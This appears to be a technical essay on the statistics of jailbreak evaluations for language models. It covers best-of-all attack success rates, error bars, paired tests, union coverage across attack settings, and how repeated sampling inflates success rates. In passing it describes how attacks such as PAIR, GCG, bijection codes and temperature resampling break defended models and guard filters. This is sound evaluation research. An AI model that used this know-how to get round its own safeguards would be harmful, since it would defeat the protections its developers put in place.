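If the attacks succeeded independently of one another, at least one would succeed on about 32 of the forty behaviours against LAT KL and 31 against LAT SFT. Chance alone can shift such a count by two or three, so LAT KL's shortfall of two is no evidence that the attacks overlap, but LAT SFT's shortfall of ten is. Against LAT SFT, several attacks probably succeed on one group of requests, while nearly all fail on another. The rates alone don't show which attacks overlap.

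On Llama3-8B with MixAT + GCG, PAIR broke three behaviours, TAP two and GCG one. The best-of-all count is six, so no two attacks broke the same behaviour, and PAIR, the strongest attack, broke only half of the six. This is little evidence about overlap in general, because with so few successes the expected total would be close to six if the attacks succeeded independently of each other.

The choice of measure can also change a ranking. The released CAT model for Zephyr-7B ranks better than the retrained one on the strongest single attack (42.5% against 55%) but slightly worse on best-of-all ASR (70% against 67.5%). MixAT and MixAT + GCG beat the earlier defences on both measures.

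### What forty behaviours can resolve

Each of the 40 behaviours is worth 2.5 percentage points, and CAT's reversal depends on a single behaviour. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, calculates error bars for such figures by treating the test questions as a random sample from a much larger pool and estimating how far the measured rate may be from the pool's rate.

The usual error bar relies on the normal approximation, $\hat p \pm 1.96\sqrt{\hat p(1-\hat p)/n}$, where $\hat p$ is the measured rate and $n$ the number of behaviours. At 0 out of 40 its width is zero, as if the tester were certain that the suite could never succeed. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Position*, a paper on error bars for small evaluations, simulated thousands of tests with known true rates and found that these intervals were too narrow. Even with 100 questions, the nominal 95% interval contained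 the true rate only 92.5% of the time. They recommend a Bayesian interval or the Wilson interval:

$$\frac{\hat p+\dfrac{z^2}{2n}\;\pm\; z\sqrt{\dfrac{\hat p(1-\hat p)}{n}+\dfrac{z^2}{4n^2}}}{1+\dfrac{z^2}{n}},\qquad z=1.96 .$$

For MixAT's 6 out of 40 on Zephyr-7B, this gives about 7% to 29%. A result of 0 out of 40 doesn't rule out a true rate of around 7%, because the chance of that result at a true rate of 7.2% is $0.928^{40}$, or 5%. Estimating a rate of 15% to within five points either way would take roughly 200 behaviours.

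These intervals also assume that the tester chose the behaviours at random. The first 40 on a list may differ from the rest, and no formula corrects for that.

### Why picking the strongest attack adds bias

The best-of-all ASR needs no statistical correction for taking a maximum over attacks, provided that the tester fixed the suite in advance. Each behaviour still contributes a single 1 or 0, depending on whether any attack succeeded, so the average is an ordinary proportion and the Wilson formula applies directly.

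The strongest-single-attack rate does need a correction, because the tester picks the winner after seeing the results. Let $p_a$ be the true rate of attack $a$ and $\hat p_a$ its measured rate. Then

$$\mathbb{E}\bigl[\max_a \hat p_a\bigr]\;\ge\;\max_a \mathbb{E}[\hat p_a]=\max_a p_a .$$

The attack with the highest measured success rate has often been lucky in the sample of behaviours, so its measured rate tends to overstate its true rate. Suppose three attacks succeed independently, each with a true rate of 30%. On 40 behaviours, each measured rate is typically off by about 7 points, and the highest of the three averages around 36%. This bias is largest when attacks nearly tie, as the three leading attacks on LAT SFT did at 30%, 30% and 27.5%. It is smaller when attacks succeed on the same behaviours, since their measured rates then rise and fall together. To remove it, a tester can choose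 the strongest attack on one set of behaviours and measure its rate on another.

Best-of-all ASR loses this advantage if the tester keeps inventing attacks until one succeeds on one of the 40 behaviours. The result is still a valid lower bound for those behaviours, but it will tend to overstate how well the attack suite does on others.

Choosing the defence with the lowest measured rate creates the opposite bias, because that rate is probably too low. *MIXAT* reports ten versions of the defence on Zephyr-7B, with the share of batches that use rephrasings running from 10% to 100%. The best-of-all ASR varied between 5% and 22.5% without a clear trend. The 60% version scored lowest, but the default is 50%, which scored 15%, so the headline result isn't simply the lowest of the ten.

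### Checking the claims against the table

The abstract of *MIXAT* reports a best-of-all ASR below 20% for its defence and above 50% for earlier ones. In the main table, plain MixAT scores 15% on Zephyr-7B, 15% on Qwen2.5-14B and 7.5% on Qwen2.5-32B, but 25% on Llama3-8B, where only the version with GCG strings gets below 20%. On Mistral-7B, which appears in an appendix, MixAT scores 52.5%, compared with 95% for CAT and 100% for PAP-AT.

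The claim about earlier defences also fails on Llama3-8B, where the released LAT KL model scores 40%. According to the main text, this model is about as robust as MixAT, but retraining with the public code did not reproduce the result. The retrained version scored 67.5%.

The text and the table also have smaller mismatches. MixAT's rate on Zephyr-7B is 12.5% in the text but 15% in the table. The first run in a separate table of repeated runs, which leaves out Human Jailbreaks, is also 12.5%, so the figure in the text may come from that smaller suite. The rate for the undefended Llama3-8B is 85% in the text and 90% in the table. These differences of one or two behaviours are well within the sampling error. The 25% matters more because it exceeds the advertised limit of 20%, although its interval (14% to 40%) includes that limit.

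### Testing two defences on the same behaviours

On Llama3-8B, the suite broke 10 behaviours under MixAT and 16 under the released LAT model. Checking whether their two intervals overlap wastes information, because both defences faced the same requests. Miller recommends taking the difference on each question and calculating the error from those differences. The standard error is then

$$\mathrm{SE}_{\text{paired}}=\sqrt{\mathrm{SE}_1^2+\mathrm{SE}_2^2-2r\,\mathrm{SE}_1\mathrm{SE}_2},$$

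where $r$ is the correlation between the two defences' results. The more they agree about which behaviours are hard to break, the smaller the error.

With so few behaviours, an exact version of the paired test (McNemar's test) is safer. It counts only the behaviours that the suite broke under one defence but not the other. If the defences are equally good, each of these behaviours is equally likely to have been broken under either one.

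Sixteen behaviours were broken under LAT and ten under MixAT, but the published rates don't show how many were broken under both. If all ten broken under MixAT were also broken under LAT, then six were broken under LAT alone and none under MixAT alone. Equally good defences would produce a split at least that lopsided 3.1% of the time. If one of the ten held under LAT, the split is 7 to 1 and the probability rises to 7.0%. If no behaviour was broken under both, the split is 16 to 10 and the probability is 33%. Whether the difference passes the customary 5% threshold can therefore depend on a single behaviour.

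DualAT lost 15 behaviours on the same model. Even with the overlap most favourable to MixAT, the split is only 5 to 0, which has a probability of 6.3%, so the data don't clearly distinguish the two defences. CAT lost 33 behaviours, and the probability for its comparison with MixAT is below 0.1% whatever the overlap.

The main table has ten defended versions of Llama3-8B. These make 45 pairs, a few of which could look different by chance. *evalci* (2026), a software library for comparing models, can apply Holm's correction across all of them. The smallest p-value must then be below 0.05/45, or about 0.11%. MixAT's lead over CAT meets this threshold, but its lead over LAT cannot. A tester can also first test whether any of the models differ. *Statistical Methods for Multiple Language Model Comparison on a Shared Evaluation* (2026) uses repeated-measures analysis of variance for this, and shows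 that with two models it gives the same answer as Miller's paired formula.

So far, each behaviour has counted as separate evidence. But if a list contains four requests about phishing, a model that refuses one will probably refuse the others. For groups of $m$ behaviours with correlation $\rho$ inside each group, the effective sample size is roughly

$$n_{\text{eff}}=\frac{n}{1+(m-1)\rho}.$$

If the forty behaviours fall into ten groups of four with a within-group correlation of $\rho=0.5$, they give only as much information as 16 independent ones. The interval around 15% then widens from 7–29% to about 5–39%. Miller gives a standard error that accounts for such groups. On a reading test with many questions about each passage, it was three times the standard error that ignores them. Bowyer and colleagues found that intervals based on this adjusted error are also unreliable on small samples,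 so a tester with 40 similar behaviours needs more behaviours as well as a better formula.

### Running the attacks again

Most of the attacks are partly random, so repeating them against the same model can give a different result. *MIXAT* reports three runs of a five-attack suite against each of three versions of Zephyr-7B. The attack success rate was 100% in every run against the undefended model, 12.5%, 17.5% and 15% against the MixAT model, and 70%, 40% and 55% against the CAT model.

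CAT's three runs all used the same 40 behaviours, so the choice of behaviours can't explain the instability of its best-of-all ASR. If each behaviour's outcome varied independently from run to run, the ASR would have a standard deviation of at most 8 points, but the observed one is 15. PAIR alone broke 17 behaviours, then 7, then 2, which is far too wide a spread for independent variation. Something must have changed the strength of the whole attack between runs, and the Wilson interval doesn't cover this kind of error.

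The main table uses CAT's first run, which was its worst, while MixAT's first run was its best. MixAT did better than CAT in all three runs, by 57.5, 22.5 and 40 points respectively, so the size of its lead depended heavily on the run.

Training is also partly random. Three MixAT models trained from different random seeds all scored 12.5%, though their rates under individual attacks differed slightly.

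### More behaviours, and different ones

For the larger test on all 240 behaviours, *MIXAT* leaves out Human Jailbreaks and GCG, which would have taken six days on one processor for each model. With the remaining attacks, CAT's best-of-all ASR fell from 70% on the first 40 behaviours to 56.2% on the full list. MixAT's rose from 0% to 6.7% (16 behaviours), with an interval of about 4% to 11%. The paper concludes that the small sample is a good proxy for the full set. This is fair for the order of the defences, but a reader who took MixAT's 0% literally would have missed all 16 behaviours on which an attack succeeded.

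Another check used 40 harmful requests from XSTest and four columns (direct requests, PAP, TAP and PAIR). MixAT again scored 0% and stayed in first place, but the order of the other defences changed. On HarmBench, with the same four columns, R2D2 and the released CAT model had tied at 70%, and PAP-AT had scored 67.5%. On the XSTest requests, R2D2 scored 95%, CAT 35% and PAP-AT 15%.

### Training on an attack in the suite

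MixAT trains on PAP rephrasings and is also tested against PAP, where its ASR is 0% on all four main models. R2D2, which trains on GCG strings, likewise has an ASR of 0% under GCG, but 65% under PAP. When a defence has trained on an attack, its ASR under that attack mostly shows whether the training worked, and its best-of-all ASR depends almost entirely on the other attacks.

MixAT does well on most of those too. TAP, PAIR, AutoDAN and Human Jailbreaks each break at most 7.5% of behaviours on the main models, although MixAT's training doesn't include them. PAP-AT, which trains only on rephrasings, doesn't achieve this. On Zephyr-7B, PAP breaks 2.5% of behaviours under that defence, but Human Jailbreaks breaks 57.5%. The four attacks that MixAT resists still resemble its training data, because they reword or frame a request in ordinary language. GCG's appended strings are less similar to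 that data, and GCG is the most successful attack against MixAT on three of the four models. Adding GCG strings to the training cut GCG's ASR on Llama3-8B from 22.5% to 2.5%. This improved the total, but the GCG column now also measures performance on an attack used in training.

The behaviours raise the same problem, because MixAT's training requests resemble HarmBench's, although they are not from its test split. In *Position*, a critique of safety evaluations, Beyer, Xhonneux and colleagues (2026) warn that a model will look more robust when its training and test requests come from similar sources. They ask for fixed, separate splits and new test requests at regular intervals.

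Hu, Dornbusch and colleagues (2026), in *Closing the Distribution Gap in Adversarial Training for LLMs*, tested the released MixAT + GCG models with a new attack, Inpainting, which uses another kind of language model to write natural-sounding requests. It succeeded on 77% of behaviours with Llama3-8B and 75% with Qwen2.5-14B. No other attack in their suite exceeded 5%.

Their own defence, DAT, has the same problem as MixAT, because it trains on requests generated by the Inpainting method. On Llama3-8B, its best-of-all ASR was 36%, compared with 77% for MixAT + GCG. Judging by the separate rates for the other attacks, the best-of-all ASR without Inpainting would be between 8% and 18% for DAT and between 4% and 10% for MixAT + GCG. The ranking could therefore depend on whether the evaluation includes Inpainting, which only DAT was trained against.

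### A model that refuses everything

A model that refused every request would score 0% against any suite. *MIXAT* therefore also reports how often each model answers the 250 harmless requests in XSTest, many of which sound dangerous. Beyer and colleagues quote one example, a question about how to stab a balloon.

On Llama3-8B, MixAT answers 40% of these harmless requests, the released LAT model 63.6%, and the undefended model 98%. LAT also has a higher ASR than MixAT (40% against 25%), so neither defence is better on both measures. MixAT + GCG does better than plain MixAT on both, with an ASR of 15% and 47.6% of harmless requests answered. R2D2 on Zephyr-7B does poorly on both, with an ASR of 77.5% and 33.6% answered.

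The three MixAT models that differed only in their random seed had identical best-of-all ASRs but answered 88.4%, 74.0% and 62.8% of the harmless requests. Two defences with the same best-of-all ASR can therefore differ greatly in how useful they are.

Developers can usually lower a model's ASR by accepting more refusals of harmless requests, or the reverse. *MIXAT* describes scaling the weight changes that training added to a model. Larger changes lowered the ASR, but above the normal strength the model began to refuse too much. The fairest comparison would adjust the defences until they answered the same number of harmless requests and then compare their ASRs. Hu and colleagues do this for the Inpainting attack by plotting its success against XSTest compliance at several settings.

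### Figures from different papers

MixAT + GCG on Llama3-8B has a best-of-all ASR of 15% in one paper and 77% in the other. Both figures can be right because they come from different tests. The 15% covers seven columns and 40 HarmBench behaviours, while the 77% covers five columns and 100 JailbreakBench behaviours, with a different judge. In the suite that tested both defences, attacks succeeded on more than twice as many behaviours against MixAT + GCG as against DAT, although comparing MixAT's published 15% with DAT's published 36% would suggest that MixAT + GCG is the stronger defence.

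Even an attack that appears in both suites may be set up differently in each. When Beyer and colleagues ran GCG against Llama-3.1-8B with several reasonable choices of prompt format, character filter and numerical precision, its ASR ranged from 71% to 85%. Without a system message it was 47%. XSTest scores also differ between papers, with the undefended Llama3-8B answering 98% of the harmless requests according to *MIXAT* and 66% according to Hu and colleagues.

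Researchers who want a valid comparison must therefore rerun the rival defences under their own suite. Beyer and colleagues point out that small, inconsistent samples save money for one paper but make every later one more expensive. They propose that each new dataset include a small fixed subset for experiments, with the full set as the standard for headline claims.

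## Union coverage: do different attacks break different behaviours?

The columns in the MixAT evaluation were different attacks, but a tester can also build a suite by running one attack at several settings, which can greatly change its success rate. Maple, Kumar and Tapwal (2026), in *Single-Configuration Attack Success Rate Is Not Enough*, mention CodeAttack, which wraps a request in program code. Against Claude-2, its success rate was 24% with Python and 74% with Go. They argue that papers tend to report one setting, often the best, which hides how typical that result is and how many more behaviours the other settings would break.

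### Two measures for the settings of one attack

Let $V$ be the settings in the test, $S(v)$ the behaviours that setting $v$ breaks, and $P$ all the behaviours. Maple and colleagues define *Union Coverage* as

$$\mathrm{UC}=\frac{\bigl|\bigcup_{v\in V}S(v)\bigr|}{|P|}.$$

This is the best-of-all ASR with a column for each setting. Their other measure, the *Variant Sensitivity Measure*, compares the best setting with the average one:

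$$\mathrm{VSM}=\frac{\text{best ASR}-\text{mean ASR}}{\text{best ASR}}.$$

VSM is 0 when all settings do equally well, and it approaches 1 when only one of many settings works. An attack with a best ASR of 80% and a VSM of 0.8 averages 16% over its settings, while one with a best ASR of 50% and a VSM of 0.2 averages 40%.

The experiment tested two attacks on 100 HarmBench behaviours, using HarmBench's own classifier as the judge. The first was PAIR, in which a second language model rewrites the request after reading the target's replies. PAIR ran for one, two or three rounds with each of the three instruction templates its developers released (roleplay, logical appeal and authority endorsement), giving nine settings. The second was bijection learning, which teaches the target a letter code through examples and then sends the request in that code. It ran with six values for the number of letters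 the code leaves unchanged and six for the number of examples, giving 36 settings.

| Attack and model | Mean ASR | Best ASR | Union Coverage | VSM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PAIR, Mistral-7B | 39.7% | 69% | 88% | 0.425 |
| PAIR, Qwen3-0.6B | 51.6% | 75% | 93% | 0.312 |
| Bijection, Mistral-7B | 15.9% | 81% | 100% | 0.803 |
| Bijection, Qwen3-0.6B | 7.1% | 52% | 85% | 0.864 |
| Bijection, Llama-3.1-8B | 2.7% | 17% | 43% | 0.842 |

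The union exceeds the best single setting by 18 to 33 percentage points. For 43 of the 100 behaviours, at least one of the 36 settings worked on Llama-3.1-8B, although the model looks fairly safe with an attack success rate of 17%.

The number of settings overstates their variety, though. In the PAIR tests, the three-round runs alone reach 88% and 93%, so the six shorter settings add nothing on either model. That would happen if the one- and two-round results were just the early part of the three-round runs. In the bijection tests, the best setting on every model leaves all 26 letters unchanged, so it encodes nothing. Encoding may therefore contribute little to the 81% on Mistral-7B. A column for the unaltered request would help show how much.

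VSM also depends heavily on how many weak settings the tester includes. On Llama-3.1-8B, 24 of the 36 bijection settings never succeeded. Leaving them out would lower VSM from 0.842 to 0.525, while Union Coverage would stay at 43%. For PAIR on Mistral-7B, counting only the three-round settings lowers VSM from 0.425 to 0.145 and again leaves Union Coverage unchanged.

### The case for publishing every setting

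Maple and colleagues want papers to report the settings tried, the ASR of each, the best and mean ASR with the VSM, and the Union Coverage. They argue that a defender who sees only the best setting may patch the model against it and miss behaviours that other settings still break. Researchers comparing two attacks would also learn whether a high score is typical of an attack or depends on one setting.

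They consider the objection that the best ASR is the right figure because it describes what an attacker can actually do. They agree that it describes the strongest single setting but reply, as Goodfellow did for different attacks, that an attacker can try several. Another objection is that readers can already find this information in the experiments that papers use to justify their settings, but papers usually report only a rate for each setting, which is not enough to calculate a union. Reporting the union often takes little extra work, since researchers who chose a best setting must have run the others too.

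This is a good reason to report union coverage rather than the mean, which is harder to justify as evidence about a defence given Goodfellow's objection to long rows of low numbers. A paper can report the union as its main result and include the separate rates in a table for diagnosis.

### Different weaknesses or extra tries?

Maple and colleagues take a union well above the best ASR as a sign that the settings are complementary, meaning they succeed on different behaviours. The three PAIR templates allow a rough check of this inference, because the independence formula from the first section predicts their union from their separate rates.

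| Model and rounds | Roleplay, logic, authority | Union | If independent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B, 1 | 19%, 17%, 24% | 48% | 48.9% |
| Mistral-7B, 2 | 42%, 31%, 47% | 75% | 78.8% |
| Mistral-7B, 3 | 53%, 55%, 69% | 88% | 93.4% |
| Qwen3-0.6B, 1 | 28%, 31%, 35% | 66% | 67.7% |
| Qwen3-0.6B, 2 | 53%, 56%, 61% | 88% | 91.9% |
| Qwen3-0.6B, 3 | 61%, 64%, 75% | 93% | 96.5% |

All six unions are slightly lower than the independence formula predicts. They would be higher than predicted if each template worked mainly where the others failed. At one round on Mistral-7B, the union could then be as high as 60%, the sum of the three rates. The largest shortfall is at three rounds on Mistral-7B, where all three templates failed on 12 behaviours and the formula predicts six or seven. Chance shifts that count by about two, so some behaviours are probably hard for every template to break.

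The 48% at one round has two very different possible explanations. If each template always breaks the same fixed set of behaviours, running the authority template three times would still break only 24% of them, so everything above 24% comes from using other templates. If instead every template has a 20% chance of success on every behaviour, three tries would break $1-0.8^3=48.8\%$ of behaviours on average, whether the tester used three templates or repeated one. The measured rates of 19%, 17% and 24% are compatible with a true rate of 20%, because chance moves each of them by about four points.

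The truth is probably in between, but we can't tell where from average rates. Chouldechova and colleagues sampled a model's responses to 100 harmful prompts at different temperatures (a setting that controls randomness). The average single-try success rate stayed mostly flat except at the highest temperatures, while individual prompts' success probabilities became far more varied.

To tell whether a suite's extra successes come from variety or just from more tries, a tester should give one template as many tries as the whole suite. For the PAIR test, this means running the authority template three times with new random seeds, counting the behaviours that at least one run breaks, and doing the same for the other two templates. If three different templates break more behaviours than three runs of any one of them, the extra successes come from variety. Three runs of the authority template are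 expected to break between 24% of behaviours, if every run breaks the same ones, and 56%, if all behaviours are equally easy to break. The three different templates together broke 48%, which is within that range.

Maple and colleagues report no such repeats. They used a single stream of attempts for each setting to separate the effects of template and depth from those of repeated sampling. This makes the rates for each setting comparable, but the union of three templates still gets three tries, compared with one for the best template.

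The 48% is a valid lower bound under either explanation, but the explanation matters to a developer who wants to repair the model. If the templates exploit separate weaknesses, training against each one may help. If most of the gain comes from luck, blocking one template achieves little, because an attacker can rerun another.

The bijection settings overlap more in the behaviours they break. On Llama-3.1-8B, the 12 settings that succeeded at least once produced 97 successes on 43 behaviours, whereas 64 behaviours would be expected if the settings succeeded independently. The union's ASR is still two and a half times the best setting's, but each behaviour had 36 tries.

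### The control, in a study of safeguards

*How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?* includes the missing control, although it mainly studies defences. Developers often stack several safeguards around a model, hoping one will catch what another misses. The researchers tested whether pairs of safeguards fail on the same behaviours, using seven safeguards for Vicuna-7B, an open model with weak safety training. They attacked the model behind each safeguard separately, running a genetic search three times on 100 behaviours.

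The researchers also ran the search three times on the model with no safeguard. Successes in any two runs had a correlation of 0.56 to 0.66, with a mean of 0.62, so agreement between two safeguards is informative about the safeguards themselves only if it exceeds this level. Pairs that exclude the strongest safeguard, a guard model that classifies prompts and responses, had a mean correlation of 0.585. None exceeded 0.62 by more than 0.026, which is well within the uncertainty. Without the control, 0.585 would have looked like a weakness that the safeguards share. The average fell to 0.171 once the researchers adjusted for how easily each behaviour broke on the unprotected model.

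The correlation of 0.62 between repeated runs suggests that a second run of the genetic search on the unprotected model would raise the attack's success rate from 74% to about 81%. The table compares this with adding the study's other attack, which is driven by a language model. The last column is an estimate.

| Target | Genetic search | Language-model attack | Either one | Two genetic runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
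| No safeguard | 74% | 22.3% | 76% | about 81% |
| Guard model | 3% | 19.3% | 21.3% | at most 6% |

On the unprotected model, repeating the genetic search would probably help more than adding the language-model attack, but the comparison favours the repeat because the genetic search has a budget thirty times larger. Behind the guard model, adding the language-model attack helps far more, despite its smaller budget. A second genetic run could at most double the success rate to 6%, and only if it broke none of the same behaviours as the first, whereas adding the language-model attack raises the rate to 21.3%. The guard recognises the stock sentences that the genetic search combines, but the language-model attack rewords the request until the guard classifies it as harmless.

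This comparison is better evidence that the two attacks are complementary than the low correlations between them reported in the first section. Randomness and the gap in success rates both lower those correlations. On the unprotected model, two runs of the language-model attack had a correlation of only 0.18 to 0.40 with each other, so this attack is unlikely to correlate strongly with a different one.

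Two runs are also too few for a reliable control. On Llama-2, which refuses more readily, the first two genetic runs had a correlation of 0.504, but adding a third run lowered the average correlation to 0.304.

Luck can distort results for combinations of defences in the opposite direction. When the researchers left out the guard and attacked the six remaining safeguards separately, they broke all six on 47% of behaviours. When they attacked the six as a stack, they succeeded on 57%. They attribute this gap to interactions between the safeguards. Random failures may also contribute, because a behaviour counts towards the 47% only if all six separate searches succeed on it.

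### Thirty attacks on ten models

A large suite makes the average even less informative about the worst case. *Jailbreak Foundry* (Fang, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) used language-model agents to turn 30 published attacks into working code, then ran them on ten models with the same dataset and judge. OpenAI's open-weight GPT-OSS-120B had the lowest mean ASR, at 9.13%. Half the attacks never succeeded on it, but one had an ASR of 82% and another 51.1%.

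The best-of-all ASR for GPT-OSS-120B is therefore at least 82%, about nine times the mean, and the separate rates don't rule out 100%. GPT-5.1 has a mean three times as high, at 29.5%, but its worst result is only 12 points higher, at 94%. GPT-3.5-Turbo is weak against all the attacks, with a mean of 78.8% and no rate below 50%. Calculated across these 30 attacks instead of the settings of one attack, VSM is 0.89 for GPT-OSS-120B and 0.21 for GPT-3.5-Turbo. A model that resists nearly all attacks can therefore have a high VSM.

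The attacks a suite needs also depend on the model. The JailCon-CIT attack had an ASR of 0% on GPT-OSS-120B, 94% on GPT-5.1 and 100% on Qwen3-14B. A tester who dropped it after trying it on GPT-OSS-120B would lose the strongest attack on GPT-5.1.

Fang and colleagues ran each attack with the settings from its own paper, so the budgets differ widely and a high ASR may partly reflect more computation. Their reproductions' success rates also differed from the published ones by 5.7 points on average and by as much as 20. A weak reproduction can make the best-of-all ASR too low.

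### What to publish

The most useful thing to publish is the success matrix, with repeated runs as separate columns. Readers can calculate the union for any group of attacks, the correlation between any two, and the gain from running one attack again. *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?* comes with per-behaviour results of this kind.

A paper can also give each attack's *unique contribution*, the amount by which the best-of-all ASR would fall without it. If $Q(A)$ is the best-of-all ASR of suite $A$, the unique contribution of attack $a$ is

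$$u(a)=Q(A)-Q(A\setminus\{a\}).$$

In the ten-behaviour example from the first section, only attack A breaks behaviours 1 and 2, only B breaks 5, and only C breaks 6. Their unique contributions are 20, 10 and 10 percentage points. These add up to 40 points, less than the best-of-all success rate of 60%, because A and B both break behaviours 3 and 4.

An attack may matter even if its unique contribution is zero. Two nearly identical attacks each score zero because either can replace the other, but removing both could lower the union considerably. Unique contributions also change with the defence. In the safeguards study, the language-model attack adds 2 points when the model is unprotected and 18.3 points when the guard is in place. Part of a unique contribution may be luck, which repeated runs can reveal.

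The third item is a curve of coverage as the suite grows. Maple and colleagues start with the best setting and add others greedily, which gives 40%, 50% and 60% in the ten-behaviour example. A greedy curve tends to flatten because the attacks that add most come first. Averaging over all groups of the same size avoids favouring one order, and gives 26.7%, 46.7% and 60%. The last step of the averaged curve, 13.3 points, equals the average unique contribution. If that step is large, another attack of a similar kind would probably break more behaviours. A second curve for repeated runs of one attack would show how much of the rise comes from variety rather than extra tries.

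### What the average still tells a defender

On Qwen3-0.6B, PAIR and bijection learning have similar unions, 93% and 85%, but their mean ASRs, which are the success rates an attacker would expect from picking a setting at random, are 51.6% and 7.1%. The difference matters if a service watches for suspicious requests, because each failed attempt gives it another chance to notice the attacker. The mean depends on which settings the tester included. An attacker who knew to use only the six bijection settings that leave the letters unchanged would succeed on 39.5% of behaviours on average.

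A defence can also improve in ways that lower the average but not the union. On Mistral-7B, the 36 bijection settings together break every behaviour. A repair that halved the ASR of every setting would lower the mean from 16% to 8%, but the union could stay at 100%, because it falls only when at least one behaviour resists all 36 settings.

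## Repeated tries and unequal attempt budgets

An attacker who tries 36 settings gets 36 chances at each behaviour. Sending the same request 36 times also gives 36 chances, because a language model's output is usually partly random and the model may comply with a request it refused a moment earlier. A success rate therefore depends on how many tries the tester allowed, and publications sometimes compare a rate from one try with a rate from hundreds.

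### One response against 392

Chouldechova and colleagues reanalyse a 2023 comparison by Huang and colleagues, who proposed an attack called Generation Exploitation. The attack leaves the request unchanged and varies only the settings that control how the model picks its next word. Huang and colleagues reported an ASR of 89% for this attack against Llama 2 13B Chat, and 31% for GCG, the gradient-based attack used in the MixAT tests.

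For GCG, Huang and colleagues spent 500 steps improving the appended string for each request, then generated a single response. For Generation Exploitation, they generated eight responses under each of 49 settings, or 392 per request. A scoring model picked the most promising of these, and the attack succeeded if the judge classified that response as harmful. Chouldechova and colleagues found that using the scoring model instead of the judge to pick the response lowers the success rate only modestly. The 89% is therefore close to the share of requests for which at least one of 392 responses was harmful.

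To see what 392 tries are worth, let $p$ be the chance that one try succeeds. If the tries are independent, the product formula from the first section applies with the same $p$ every time. All $K$ tries fail with probability $(1-p)^K$, so the chance of at least one success is

$$1-(1-p)^K .$$

With $p=1\%$ and $K=392$, this is $1-0.99^{392}$, or 98%. A request that the model refuses 99 times out of 100 would almost always count as broken. If every request had the same $p$, a value of 0.56% would produce the 89%.

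Chouldechova and colleagues suggest a fairer comparison. GCG produces a candidate string at each of its 500 steps, so a tester could generate responses to 392 of those strings and count the request as broken if any string works. GCG's success rate might then be far above 31%, but the published figures don't show how far.

### What a success rate estimates

Chouldechova and colleagues liken the mistake to a medical trial that compares two-year survival under a new treatment with three-year survival under the old one. Adding patients wouldn't help, because the two numbers measure different things.

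They treat a measured ASR as an estimate of an underlying probability. The tester has to define that probability by specifying a criterion for success, a population of harmful requests, the conditions of the attack, and a rule for turning several tries into one result. Changing the number of tries changes the quantity being estimated, so error bars, which show only the precision of each estimate, can't make a one-try rate comparable with a 392-try rate.

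The population of requests matters in the same way. Some papers conclude that a model is more vulnerable in one risk area than another because its ASR is higher there. Chouldechova and colleagues object that nobody has matched the difficulty of the requests, so those in one area may be much harder than those in the other. The comparison would make sense if both sets of requests reflected what users actually ask, since it would then describe how often the model misbehaves in practice.

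### Resampling with no attack at all

Chouldechova and colleagues also reran the experiment on the 7B and 13B chat versions of Llama 2, using the original 100 requests. To separate the effect of the settings from that of the extra tries, they generated 49 responses to each request under each of the 49 settings, about 240,000 per model. On the 13B model, the one-try ASR stayed mostly flat at about 20%, as described in the previous section, but the share of requests with at least one harmful response in 49 tries rose as the settings became more random. On the 7B model, the one-try rate also climbed noticeably with temperature. Most of the gain on the 13B model came from combining random settings with many tries, whereas Huang and colleagues had concluded that some settings make models more vulnerable.

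Chouldechova and colleagues also tested 160 requests from a study by Chu and colleagues, which compared 17 attack methods on eight models. That study gave each attack about 50 tries but the unmodified requests only one. Chouldechova and colleagues sent each unmodified request to Llama 2 7B Chat 50 times at temperature 2.0, and for 83% of the requests the judge called at least one response harmful. The best attack in the original study had reached 88%, plus or minus four points, and most of the others were below 60%.

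The 83% and the 88% come from different judges. Chouldechova and colleagues expect the judges to agree on most responses, but they don't claim that the rates are directly comparable. Many of the requests are also not very harmful, such as one for tips on using adult dating apps. They found that complying would clearly violate OpenAI's policy for only one of the ten requests about political activities. Both rates therefore partly measure willingness to answer ordinary questions. Even so, the result is a good reason to test any new many-try attack against plain resampling with the same number of tries. As a stronger baseline, they recommend Best-of-N, which randomly alters the request before each try.

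### The same average with different curves

A one-try ASR of 20% doesn't determine what ten tries will achieve. Let $p_b$ be the chance that one try breaks behaviour $b$. The expected ASR after $K$ tries is

$$\mathrm{ASR}_K=\operatorname*{mean}_b\bigl[1-(1-p_b)^K\bigr].$$

The table applies this to three made-up models with the same one-try rate.

| How the model behaves | 1 try | 3 tries | 10 tries | 100 tries |
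|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fails every time on 20% of behaviours, never on the rest | 20% | 20% | 20% | 20% |
| Fails 40% of the time on half the behaviours, never on the rest | 20% | 39% | 50% | 50% |
| Fails 20% of the time on every behaviour | 20% | 49% | 89% | 100% |

If $\bar p$ is the one-try rate, the rate after $K$ independent tries always lies between the top and bottom rows:

$$\bar p\;\le\;\mathrm{ASR}_K\;\le\;1-(1-\bar p)^K .$$

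The lower limit holds because an extra try cannot undo a success. The upper limit follows from Jensen's inequality. The function $(1-p)^K$ curves upwards, so its average over behaviours is at least its value at the average $p$. Variation between behaviours therefore lowers the rate after many tries, whereas variation between tries at a single behaviour, such as from changing the attack setting each time, can only raise it.

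Raising the temperature moves a model down the table. At temperature 0, the model nearly always gives the same response to a given request, so each $p_b$ is close to 0 or 1. At higher temperatures, many behaviours have a small chance of success, even where the average $p_b$ stays the same.

*MIXAT* found this pattern on a defended model. It attacked the MixAT version of Llama3-8B with strings from GCG, sampling ten responses per request at each of several temperatures. As the temperature rose, the average ASR did not change significantly, but the share of requests with at least one harmful response in ten went up. An attacker who can raise the temperature and resample would probably do better than GCG's 22.5% in the main test, so the model's best-of-all ASR of 25% may be well below what such an attacker could reach.

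### When a success may not recur

When a model's outputs are random, a 1 in the success matrix records that an attack worked once. An attack with a 20% chance of breaking a behaviour may succeed when the tester runs it, but it still has only a 20% chance next time. The best-of-all ASR therefore tends to overstate how often the winning attacks would work again. To estimate that rate, a tester has to rerun those attacks and collect new responses.

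The best-of-all ASR is still a lower bound on the worst case if the threat model allows at least as many tries as the tester used. The threat model must set some limit, because an attacker with unlimited tries would eventually break every behaviour. A model that samples from its whole vocabulary gives every possible text, including harmful text, a nonzero probability.

*The Great Pretender* (Monteuuis, Chen and Petit, 2026) argues that a prompt should count as successful only if it succeeds repeatedly. If tries are independent, the chance that all $k$ succeed is $p^k$, so this rate falls as $k$ grows, while the at-least-one rate rises. For the model in the bottom row of the table, ten tries give 89% under the at-least-one rule and almost 0% under the all-ten rule. For the model in the top row, both rules give 20%.

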